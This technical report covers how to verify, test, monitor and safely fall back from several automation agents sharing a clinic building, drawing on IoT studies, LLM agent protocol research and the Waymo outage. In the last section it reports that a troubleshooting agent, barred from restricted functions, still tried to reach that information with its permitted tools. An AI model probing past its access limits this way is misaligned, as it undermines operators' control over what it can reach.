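Checking real program code removes one source of error, the hand-written model. Trimananda, Aqajari and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Automatically Detecting Conflicting Interactions between Smart Home IoT Applications*, did this for pairs of apps on Samsung's SmartThings platform. They collected 198 official and 69 third-party apps, which form 35,511 pairs. Only 2,844 of these pairs could plausibly interact, and at least two researchers read the code of each one:

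| How the apps interact | Pairs | Pairs in conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Through a shared device | 1,438 | 829 (58%) |
| Through light, motion, water or sound | 325 | 294 (90%) |
| Through the home's shared "mode" setting | 1,081 | 124 (11%) |

One pair of apps breaks the clinic's first requirement. A fire app unlocks the front door when it detects smoke, and a second app locks it when a resident's presence tag leaves the home. If someone escapes with the tag, the second app locks the door while others may still be inside.

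A software lock like SafeHome's wouldn't solve this. If the second app held the software lock until the resident came home, the fire app couldn't unlock the door at all. One goal has to take priority over the other, rather than the apps taking turns. This is why the clinic's door-access agent must not relock an exit until staff reset the alarm.

Like HomeGuard's results, the percentages describe a catalogue of apps. The 90% figure assumes that every lamp is close enough to the light sensor to affect it. The researchers also counted it as a conflict when one app turned a light on and another turned it off for lack of motion, though some residents would want this behaviour.

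The model checker IoTCheck runs the apps' own code with simulated devices. To limit the search, it reduces a temperature sensor's readings to a few values, such as one hot and one cold. It searches exhaustively for up to 30 minutes, then selectively for up to 30 more. It covers shared devices and the mode setting, but only issues warnings about physical effects.

IoTCheck found 831 conflicting pairs and, according to Trimananda and colleagues, raised no false alarms. They counted a conflict as genuine if it could occur in the code, even if a resident would welcome it. The checker also found 54 conflicts that the researchers had overlooked, which is good evidence that people reading code miss unusual sequences.

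The reported detection rate of 95.7% is less secure. IoTCheck didn't finish checking 800 of the 2,083 pairs it could run, and the researchers had seen no conflict in 784 of those and counted them as harmless. Where the checker did finish, 11% of the pairs they had judged harmless turned out to conflict. At that rate, the 784 pairs would contain about 90 more conflicts, and the detection rate would be about 87%. The true rate is probably higher, because the checker usually found a conflict in under half a minute, so the pairs it didn't finish are less likely to contain one. For a door or a lift, an unfinished check should still count as a failed one.

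The team inspected many groups of three apps and found no new kind of interaction. Checking apps in pairs can still miss effects that add up, such as the combined noise of three appliances in the IoTSeer test.

### Verifying the parts separately

Contracts can make larger systems manageable. A contract lists what an agent assumes about the rest of the building and what it guarantees in return. For the clinic's lift, the contracts might be:

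| Part | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Reservation software | Robots enter the landing only with a reservation | The landing is empty when a robot arrives |
| Fleet agent | The landing is empty | The robot leaves the lift within 60 seconds |
| Lift controller | Each robot leaves within 60 seconds | Outside alarms, the lift reaches the next robot within five minutes |

The engineer verifies each part alone, using its assumption in place of everything else, and then checks that another part guarantees each assumption. *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013) gives the simplest form of this rule for two components and notes that this form doesn't support circular reasoning. Splitting the system this way can greatly reduce the number of state combinations to check. If contracts split ten agents with six states each into two groups of five, each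 group has 7,776 combinations, compared with about 60 million for all ten agents together. The engineer also has to check the contracts that join the groups, but this usually takes far less work.

Circular assumptions are acceptable for some safety properties. Suppose the water heater stays below 50 kW as long as the battery charger has done so until now, and the charger stays below 50 kW as long as the heater has. If both start below 50 kW, neither can be the first to exceed it, because each can do so only after the other has. The contracts that Adalat and colleagues use for shielded agents can depend on each other in this way.

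The argument fails for progress properties. Suppose robot A promises to leave the lift once B has left the landing, and B promises to leave the landing once A has left the lift. If both stand still for ever, neither assumption comes true, so both contracts hold even though the lift is deadlocked. A deadline doesn't help if its clock starts only when the other robot moves.

*TaDA Live* (2019), a method for proving that concurrent programs finish, avoids this circularity by sorting promises of progress into layers. An agent with promises still to keep may wait only for a promise in a lower layer than all of them. This works for the same reason that numbering the lift and its lobbies does. In the clinic, at least one robot must promise to move without waiting for the other.

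Contracts can also conceal failures when a learned agent meets them only most of the time. *ScenicProver* (2025) calculates the probability that a system with learned parts satisfies a contract, and it counts a run as satisfying the contract whenever the contract's assumption is false. Suppose the contract assumes that the power fails during a fire alarm, and this happens in 1% of test runs. A score of 99.5% could then mean that the agent failed in half of those runs. The engineer should ask for the success rate among runs in which the assumption held.

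### Proofs about learned and language-model agents

Recent research has produced stronger results for models and protocols than for running agents. The 2026 survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* found no study that had model-checked language-model agents on realistic long tasks, where a plan may contain hundreds of actions. It rated monitoring during operation as the most mature approach.

In *TraceFix*, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model write coordination protocols for several agents, including the locks and messages they would use. A model checker searched each protocol for deadlocks and a few other faults, and the language model revised the protocol after each counterexample. Across 48 tasks, some set in simulated laboratories and factories, 30 protocols passed the first check and the rest passed after at most four repairs. The largest protocol had 7.7 million states, and every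 final check took less than a minute.

All nine tasks that needed only locks passed on the first attempt. The faults arose when agents had to handle both messages and retries. In one recurring case, a coordinating agent expected a fixed number of messages and stopped after receiving them. Another agent's tool then failed, and that agent sent an extra message that no agent was left to answer. The clinic's fleet agent could make the same mistake if it closed a job after two confirmations while a robot was still retrying a door.

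Xia and colleagues then ran the protocols with language-model agents in simulation. The table shows 432 runs of each arrangement with GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025:

| Arrangement | All objectives met | Deadlock or livelock |
|---|---|---|
| Verified protocol in the prompt, software blocks undeclared locks and messages | 81.5% | 8.8% |
| Verified protocol in the prompt only | 69.7% | 21.1% |
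| Software handles all locks and messages for the agents | 44.7% | 4.5% |
| Agents talk in a shared chat | 29.3% | 32.6% |

The checker proved that the protocols had no deadlocks, but agents using them still got stuck. The proof covered a protocol with a limited number of waiting messages, and the agents received that protocol as an instruction. The software blocked undeclared locks and messages but let the agents take permitted steps in the wrong order. In a separate comparison of 15 tasks, verifying the protocols still reduced deadlock or livelock from 31.1% to 14.1%. The checker didn't test for livelock or starvation, so the protocols themselves may have allowed some of the remaining stalls.

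The arrangement with the fewest deadlocks met all its objectives in fewer than half of its runs because its agents couldn't adapt when a tool failed. Each verified protocol for the clinic should therefore include a way to continue after a door or robot fails.

A proof is more useful if it doesn't depend on the language model following instructions. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model* (2026) describes AgentVerify, which treats the language model as a source of unpredictable answers and checks the program around it. If the lift is proven safe whatever the fleet agent requests, the proof still holds when the model is replaced. Progress is harder to prove this way, because the proof must also cover a fleet agent that does nothing.

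Checking individual plans is another option. *Logic-Based Verification of Task Allocation for LLM-Enabled Multi-Agent Manufacturing Systems* (2026) describes software that compared a language model's plans with temporal-logic rules about the order of tasks and the use of a shared assembly station. In the smallest scenario, with two robots and two rules, the share of rules satisfied rose from 50% to 92.5%, but some plans still broke a rule. A correct plan also doesn't guarantee that the robots will carry it out correctly.

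### A certificate for a learned heating controller

In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) attempted a proof for physical control. A single learned policy set temperatures in eight simulated zones in Morocco, and they certified that it would keep every zone between 20 and 26 °C.

The method estimates how strongly the next temperature can respond to small changes in the current temperatures, the weather and the policy's commands. It multiplies these sensitivities by the distance from a state to the nearest simulated example, which gives a safety buffer of about 1 °C. If every possible state lies near an example, and every example leads to temperatures between about 21 and 25 °C, the real temperatures must stay between 20 and 26 °C.

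The evidence doesn't establish either condition. Ziadi and colleagues report that the simulated temperatures stayed between 20 and 26 °C, not within the narrower range. They also measured how close the examples were to each other, which doesn't show that every possible state has an example nearby. Covering all combinations of eight temperatures at their stated distance of 0.0107 °C would take more than 10¹⁹ examples, but a simulated year has only 52,560 time steps. The sensitivities are the largest values found in the data, so the true values could be larger.

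The certificate also applies to a different policy from the ones that produced the headline results. One policy cut energy use by 27.6%, and another cut comfort violations by 67% but still had a zone outside the comfort range 15.4% of the time. The team then retrained the second policy with almost all the weight on comfort and certified that version. The method is a useful proposal, but it proves nothing about a real building and covers one controller instead of several agents.

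Some researchers use statistics in place of a proof. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, combined training with statistical model checking, which estimates failure rates from sampled runs. They also tested the learned controllers in physical experiments. The safe operating regions they found were 6 and 224 times as large as mathematically certified ones on two standard control problems. However, statistical assurance is weaker than a proof, and each problem involved a single machine.

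### From simulation to supervised operation

Since proofs stop at the edge of the model, the clinic also needs tests that introduce real equipment in stages:

| Stage | What is real | Faults it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The agents' software | Conflicts, stalls, rare orders of events | Errors in the simulated building |
| Real controllers, simulated equipment | Controllers, network and protocols | Wrong priorities, slow messages, mismatched names | Sticking dampers, slipping wheels |
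| Integrated fire and life-safety test | The whole building, without patients | Wrong wiring, agents that undo an emergency response | Crowds and unusual weather |
| Supervised operation | The whole building in use | Unexpected behaviour by people and agents | Events too rare for the trial |

A simulated test should check the devices that were supposed to stay unchanged as well as those the agent was asked to control. *SMH-Bench* (2026) does this for language models in simulated homes with up to 135 devices. The best of 13 models completed 85.2% of tasks on average, but only 64% of those that involved scheduling an automation. Newer models may do better. The benchmark tests one agent at a time, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that four agents can share a building.

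The second stage, called hardware-in-the-loop testing, connects the clinic's actual controllers to a computer that simulates fans, doors and temperatures. Engineers can safely command the simulated fan to run against a closed damper and see whether the real controller stops it.

For the integrated test, staff set off a smoke detector while a robot is in the lift, another is in a doorway and the ventilation agent is cooling the building. They check that the exits release, the fans and dampers move in the right order, and the lift goes to the correct floor. They then watch for several minutes in case an agent tries to restore its previous commands. They repeat the test on standby power and during the reset, because in the model a request could disappear when an alarm ended. The fire authority has to agree to the test in advance.

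Supervised operation can begin with the agents proposing commands while the conventional system controls the building. Staff can then spot bad commands but can't see their effects, because the building is still responding to the conventional system. Next, staff approve each joint action, and later they let the agents act alone during hours when someone is watching. The agents should take control of the isolation room last, after staff have confirmed that its conventional controller can take over.

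### Causing faults on purpose

Fault injection means creating a failure deliberately to see how the system responds. For the clinic, the main cases are:

| Fault | How to create it | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Lost message | Drop the lift's confirmation that its doors are open | The robot stays still and asks again |
| Delayed sensor | Hold back a pressure reading for 30 seconds | The controller marks the reading as old and uses its fallback |
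| Restarted agent | Stop the fleet agent just after it reserves the landing | It finds its robots and reservations before sending commands |
| Power cut | Cut the supply while a robot is in a doorway and motors are running | Exits release, critical fans restart on standby power, other loads return one at a time |

The timing of a fault matters as much as its type. If a delivery has 12 steps, testing each of the four faults at every step takes 48 tests. Testing every pair of these faults would take 1,128 more, so engineers would run the pairs in simulation and repeat those with the worst results on real equipment. A power cut deserves particular attention because it can cause the other three faults at once.

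Injecting faults also reveals weaknesses that ordinary runs do not. Xia and colleagues found the smallest difference between verified and unverified protocols in runs without faults, and larger differences when they injected one or two faults. Testing only without faults would therefore have understated the value of verification.

### What 300 clean runs prove

If a failure has probability *p* in each run, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the clean runs can't rule out with 95% confidence:

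*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

| Clean runs | Failure rate is below |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A test of 300 deliveries without a failure supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 1%. If the clinic makes 40 deliveries a day, that could still mean up to 146 failures a year. One failure in the test raises the upper limit on the rate to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of test deliveries, so the team would need about 474 deliveries to support the same claim. If the engineer repairs the fault, the count for the new version starts again at zero.

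The formula assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real operation. Repeating one delivery 300 times on a quiet night provides little evidence about a busy morning. Near-identical runs, like those with the ordering rule in DPBench, provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. It is better to vary the starting positions, timing, loads and faults, and to report ordinary and emergency conditions separately. A failure that occurs in one of every ten fire alarms may barely change an overall failure rate that includes thousands of easy deliveries.

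### After an update, and what the rules require

A change to one agent can invalidate evidence about the others. The engineer should decide in advance what each kind of change requires:

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of a learned policy or language model | Simulation, fault injection, supervised operation and the count of clean runs |
| New agent | The interaction graph, model checks and contracts, then every test stage it can affect |
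| New permissions for an existing agent | The same as for a new agent |
| Changed lift, door or fire-control software | Its contract, the hardware tests and the integrated fire test |
| Moved sensors, walls or equipment | The graph, the building model and the affected physical tests |

Every counterexample should become a permanent test, so that a later version can't reintroduce the lost lift request unnoticed. Vendor contracts should forbid automatic updates, because a cloud service could otherwise replace a tested model overnight.

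Functional-safety standards apply to equipment that people depend on to prevent harm. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, sorts safety functions into four integrity levels. For a function in continuous use, the lowest level requires an average of fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this by testing alone would take 300,000 hours without a failure, or about 34 years. The standard therefore also requires evidence about design, hardware and development, and an analysis of every modification, all of which are far easier to provide for a simple pressure switch than for a language model.

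In the European Union, Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery, as adopted in 2023, will affect robots and powered equipment from January 2027. It requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. Someone who alters a machine in a way its manufacturer didn't plan, creating a hazard that needs new protective measures, can take on the manufacturer's legal duties. These alterations can be digital, so connecting a new agent to an existing robot could qualify. Before buying, owners should confirm the current text and dates with the authorities and ask whether a policy that stops learning after installation counts as "self-evolving".

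## Running the system, noticing stalls and recovering

Testing can't reveal every way the clinic's agents might block each other, so staff also have to watch for stalls in daily use. Unlike an overload, which trips a relay, a stall may not trigger anything, because every machine can be working correctly while a job waits.

### What to monitor

| Signal | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Age of the oldest unmet request | Deadlock, starvation or a lost request |
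| Reversals of one device per hour | Oscillation, livelock or two agents writing to one priority slot |
| Refused commands, by agent and reason | An agent with an outdated plan, or a check that is too strict |
| Leases that expired during use | A slow device, a stuck robot or a crashed agent |
| Overrides still in force, with age and owner | A forgotten manual command |

The monitor should measure a request's age from the original order, even after retries. Otherwise an agent that cancels and resends its request every five minutes will never appear to have waited more than five minutes. The monitor also needs its own list of orders. In the earlier model of the lift, the reservation software deleted robot B's request during a fire alarm, so a monitor that read only that software's queue would show no robot waiting.

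An agent that has crashed can look like one with nothing to report. *Turn-Taking and Coordination in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems for Real-Time Applications* (Hildebrandt, 2026) considers language-model agents that support nuclear plant operators. It recommends displaying how slowly each agent is responding and when it last received new information. An agent with nothing to add sends an explicit "pass", so staff can tell a deliberate silence from a timeout.

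### Setting a stall alarm

Suppose the clinic's robots request the lift 50 times a day. The engineer records 1,000 normal waits over 20 days and expects about one real stall in the same period:

| Alarm after | Normal waits that were longer | False alarms per day | False alarms per real stall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 150 | 7.5 | 150 |
| 4 minutes | 40 | 2 | 40 |
| 6 minutes | 10 | 0.5 | 10 |
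| 10 minutes | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |

Staff would soon learn to ignore a two-minute alarm. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with domestic and international partners, warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes. It advises owners to compare the numbers of false alarms and real faults, as the last column does.

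A ten-minute alarm is quieter but may come too late. Urgent medicine has to arrive within 20 minutes of the order. If the robot needs 2 minutes to reach the lift, staff need 6 minutes to free it, and the rest of the trip takes 4 minutes, the alarm has to sound after at most

*20 − 2 − 6 − 4 = 8 minutes*

Six minutes is therefore a reasonable setting for medicine, although it causes a false alarm every other day. Linen can have the ten-minute alarm. The estimated false-alarm rate for that setting is rough because it rests on a single long wait. By the earlier rule for one failure in *n* runs, the true rate could be as high as 4.7 in 1,000, or about one false alarm every four days.

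The software can shorten the delay by also checking whether the lift has moved. If a request has waited four minutes and the lift hasn't moved in that time, the software can alert staff at once. If the lift has been moving, it is probably just busy, and the software can wait until six minutes. It should still alert staff if the request is waiting then, because a busy lift can leave one robot waiting indefinitely.

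### When many agents fail together

Agents can back each other up only if they fail separately. Suppose the isolation room has a main controller and a spare, and each is down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each controller's downtime comes from a shared power supply, both are down at least 0.1% of the time, or nearly nine hours a year, and adding a third controller on the same supply would barely reduce that.

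Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The clinic's agents could share several such causes:

| Shared part | What can happen | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | All agents misread a situation in the same way, or change after one update | Fixed limits outside the model |
| Cloud service | Agents stop responding together | Conventional controllers on site |
| Network | Commands, readings and heartbeats all disappear | Wired interlocks |
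| Power supply | Fans, lift and controllers stop | Standby power for critical equipment |
| Staff on duty | Every agent asks for help at once | A safe default if nobody answers |

The last row describes what happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it may proceed and waits for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog. The company had introduced these checks early in its deployment and had not yet adapted them to its larger fleet.

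In a filing to the California regulator, Waymo (2026) reports that signals began to fail around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above their usual level, answers slowed, and some cars stood still at intersections. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. The 829 cars that drove in the affected area made 1,593 stops that met the regulator's definition of a stoppage, which requires at least two minutes. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself.

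The total includes ordinary traffic delays, so it probably exaggerates the number of stalls. But even a temporary stop can do harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), also filed on behalf of the city's emergency services, reports that a disabled Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Reports of problems peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after the service had stopped taking passengers, so suspending new work didn't clear the cars already in the way.

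Fortune (2025) quoted Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, who blamed an "operational management failure" rather than a software fault in the cars. This fits Waymo's timeline. Requesting help in uncertain situations is a sensible rule for one car, but the power cut put many cars in that position at once, and they all depended on the same assistants. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) adds that mobile networks also failed, which may have worsened the delays, although Waymo attributes them to the volume of requests.

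The clinic could have the same problem on a smaller scale. If one person is on duty and takes two minutes to answer each question from an agent, four questions an hour are easy to handle. But if a power cut prompts 20 questions at once, the last answer comes after 40 minutes. Each question therefore needs a default action, such as "if nobody answers within a minute and the way is clear, move to the nearest bay". The clinic also needs an alarm for a sudden rise in questions. Waymo has since added one, along with a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power.

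In some ways the clinic is better off than Waymo was. It has two robots instead of hundreds of cars, and someone can push a robot aside. Its agents also come from different vendors, so they are less likely to react the same way. But a power cut stops the clinic's fans and lift directly, whereas Waymo's cars carried their own power. Outside help may also be slow. The San Francisco fire department received 801 calls in the 24 hours from that morning, compared with a daily average of 507, and SFMTA notes that power cuts bring calls to free people from lifts and check building alarms.

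Driverless cars in a fleet can also fail together without a power cut. On 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped on the streets of Wuhan, trapping some passengers for up to two hours, as Gioino (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Police blamed a "system failure", but its cause was still under investigation when Reuters (2026) reported their statement the next day, so it is not clear from these reports which shared part was responsible.

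### Three operating modes

When coordination fails, the clinic needs a simpler way to run. CISA recommends that any process using AI be able to revert to conventional automation or manual control, and that owners set thresholds for switching. Its voluntary guidance covers building management, fire control and access control, and leaves each owner to choose the thresholds.

| Mode | Who controls the equipment | What runs in the clinic |
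|---|---|---|
| Coordinated control | Agents, through the pre-dispatch check | Everything |
| Local control | Conventional controllers with fixed setpoints | Isolation-room fans, ordinary ventilation at a fixed speed, heating at 21 °C, doors by staff badge; water heater and battery charger at separate hours |
| Manual control | Staff at the equipment or its panel | Isolation-room fans and other essential equipment |

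In the local and manual control modes, the robots wait in their bays, and staff carry urgent medicine. The fire panel, escape-door releases and lift controller work as usual in every mode.

The clinic might use these rules to change modes:

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Coordinated to local | The check's heartbeat is missing for 10 seconds, the isolation room's pressure is wrong for 30 seconds, the meter reads more than the reserved power, three stall alarms sound within 10 minutes, or staff press a button |
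| Local to manual | A local controller or its sensor fails, and a technician takes over |
| Manual to local | The technician has repaired the fault and confirmed the readings with a separate instrument |
| Local to coordinated | Staff know the cause, the building has been stable for 30 minutes, and the technician approves |

Software can move the clinic into local control, but only a person can return control to the agents. If both changes were automatic, an unreliable network could switch the building back and forth every few minutes. The plant room is empty at night, so nobody would be there to take manual control. The isolation room therefore needs a spare conventional controller for those hours, with its own sensor and power supply.

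A fault in one agent needn't stop the others. If the fleet agent crashes, the robots can park while ventilation stays under coordinated control. But four agents that can each be on or off have 16 possible combinations, and the engineer should allow only those the clinic has tested.

### Restarting without a surge or a new deadlock

A restart can itself cause a failure, as happened at Amazon's cloud service in October 2025. According to InfoQ (2025), a race condition in the software that managed network addresses made a database called DynamoDB unreachable, and other services that depended on it failed too. One of these managed the leases on Amazon's servers. Thousands of leases expired during the outage, according to *Inside AWS Latest Outage* by Panto, a software vendor. When the database returned, the lease manager tried to renew them all at once and became too overloaded to make progress.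 Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart many of the lease manager's machines.

According to *AWS DynamoDB US-East-1 Outage Explained* (Bellew, 2025), engineers repaired the database's address records at 2:25 am, and the leases recovered at 5:28 am. The restart problem therefore outlasted the original fault by about three hours.

Retries could overload the clinic's pre-dispatch check in a similar way. Suppose 60 requests arrive after a restart and the check takes four seconds for each. After a minute, it has processed 15. If the agents then resend the other 45, the queue holds 90 requests, half of them duplicates. The check should detect repeated requests by their identifiers and accept only a few new ones at a time.

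A safe restart after a power cut might follow this order:

1. The fire panel, door releases and isolation-room controller start on standby power.
2. Technicians restore the network and sensors and check the clocks, since a wrong clock can make a lease last too long.
3. The software cancels all old leases. Staff or sensors locate every robot, and the software records the space each one occupies as reserved.
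4. Staff clear the lift, lobbies and doorways, moving one robot at a time.
5. Electrical loads return one by one.
6. The agents reconnect, at first only to read data. The energy agent gets its control back first, followed by the ventilation, door-access and fleet agents. Each makes a new plan from the current record, as in HearthNet.

Skipping the third step could recreate the lift deadlock, because reservation software that started with an empty list might send robot B into the lobby while robot A was still in the lift. The order in the fourth step matters too. Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, observed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first. This is hard to arrange if the software treats each car as independent.

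The fifth step prevents an electrical surge. After a long power cut, the water is cold and the batteries are low, so loads that normally run at different times all start together. With the loads from the earlier example, the restart could look like this:

| Load | Power | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed load, including the isolation room | 80 kW | 80 kW |
| Ordinary ventilation | 30 kW | 110 kW |
| Water heater | 35 kW | 145 kW |
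| Robot chargers | 10 kW | 155 kW |
| Battery charger | 50 kW | 205 kW: must wait |

The battery charger can start after the water heater has finished, which brings the total to 170 kW. Fans and pumps draw extra current as they start, so each needs time to settle before the next load returns. If the clinic is still on a standby generator, the limit will probably be lower, and the charger and heater should stay off.

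### The people on duty

Hildebrandt argues that adding a person to a group of agents doesn't give that person control. Each agent works from a snapshot of the situation, so its answer may be out of date by the time it arrives. Several agents may answer the same question at once, keep replying to each other, or seem to agree even though none has checked the evidence. An operator who joins halfway through would have to read the whole exchange while the plant kept changing.

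The paper recommends letting operators direct a question to one agent, ask what has changed since a given time, and pause the agents while they inspect the evidence. Every claim should show its source and time. These recommendations are based on earlier research about teams and automation rather than an experiment. The clinic can test them by checking whether a technician who has been away for an hour can use the display to find out within two minutes what is running, what is waiting and what needs a decision.

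Hildebrandt's agents mainly read and advise, so pausing them leaves the plant under its normal control. The clinic's agents command equipment, and their last commands would stay in force during a pause. The clinic's pause button should therefore also switch that equipment to local control.

The operator's display should show the following:

- the current mode and the reason for the last change
- the command in force on each important device, who sent it and when
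- the oldest waiting requests and the age of the sensor readings
- disagreements between agents
- decisions that need a person, with the deadline and the default if nobody answers

Staff also need to know who may override what:

| Person | May do | May not do |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse in charge | Stop a robot, refuse robots at the isolation room, ask for local control | Change device priorities |
| Building technician | Override a device, change modes, disconnect an agent | Override the fire panel |
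| Fire officer | Take over fans, dampers and lifts from the fire controls | – |
| Vendor's support staff | Advise, and make changes that the technician approves | Take control remotely on their own |

The clinic should also decide who moves a stuck robot, so that the job doesn't fall to a nurse who is treating a patient. At a public hearing after the San Francisco power cut, Waymo and city officials agreed that first responders had to move too many stalled cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

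CISA advises limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision. A technician can't sensibly approve every change in fan speed, and CISA warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. So people should approve changes to modes, permissions and limits, while interlocks handle anything that could cause harm within seconds. The guidance also says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such systems. The clinic's fleet agent can choose the order of deliveries, but it shouldn't decide whether a doorway is safe to enter.

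Sometimes no single agent has chosen the harmful outcome. When the ventilation and energy agents together drew 215 kW, each vendor could have shown its agent had followed its rules. CISA says people are ultimately responsible for functional safety and owners should define everyone's role in advance. The clinic should name one person who is responsible for the agents' joint behaviour and has the power to refuse an update or disconnect an agent. Without that power, the person would be blamed for others' decisions. Legal liability still depends on local law and the contracts, so the logs need to record which version of each agent requested a command, which rule allowed it and what information was available at the time.

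Staff can also lose the skill to run equipment without AI. CISA recommends training them to check the AI's output against other instruments and their own senses. Practicing local and manual control for an hour every few months would maintain these skills and might reveal a missing key or a controller with an old setpoint.

### Can an agent do the troubleshooting?

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026), in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents*, tested whether language models could respond to failures in a smart home. They wrote 50 cases with the help of Claude Opus 4.7, checked them by hand and used 25 for the final test. The cases included power cuts, cloud outages, conflicting sensors and automations that stopped halfway.

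The study compared six models in four arrangements. The first used the model as supplied, and the second added automatically improved prompts. In the other two, the model worked in a loop. ReAct alternates between reasoning, acting and observing the result, while Reflexion also makes the model criticise its mistakes and remember the lessons. The table averages the published F1 scores of the six models, and compares the failure cases with 250 ordinary requests that involved several devices:

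| Arrangement | Ordinary requests | Failure cases |
|---|---|---|
| Model as supplied | 69.8% | 43.4% |
| Improved prompts | 73.4% | 43.2% |
| ReAct | 68.3% | 43.5% |
| Reflexion | 67.9% | 42.3% |

The averages don't support Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez's conclusion that the loops did better than the basic models on failures and should be used for them. The best result, 48.6% with ReAct, had a margin of error of 10 percentage points, and the same model scored 47.0% without ReAct. With 25 cases, the test was too small to detect a modest benefit.

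The low scores are a more useful finding. An answer with two of the four correct actions and two wrong ones would have an F1 score of 50%, and in the clinic either wrong action could make the fault worse. Most of the models dated from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The live trial used dummy devices and a few real ones, such as a smart light, and deliberately left out anything critical.

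A troubleshooting agent could still save the clinic's technicians time by searching logs and suggesting causes. It should have read-only access, and a technician should confirm each diagnosis and make the repair. In the live trial, the researchers kept the agent out of restricted functions by limiting its tools, although it still tried to find the information with the tools it had. The troubleshooting agent should also run on site. If it used the same cloud service as the other agents, staff couldn't use it to diagnose an outage of that service.
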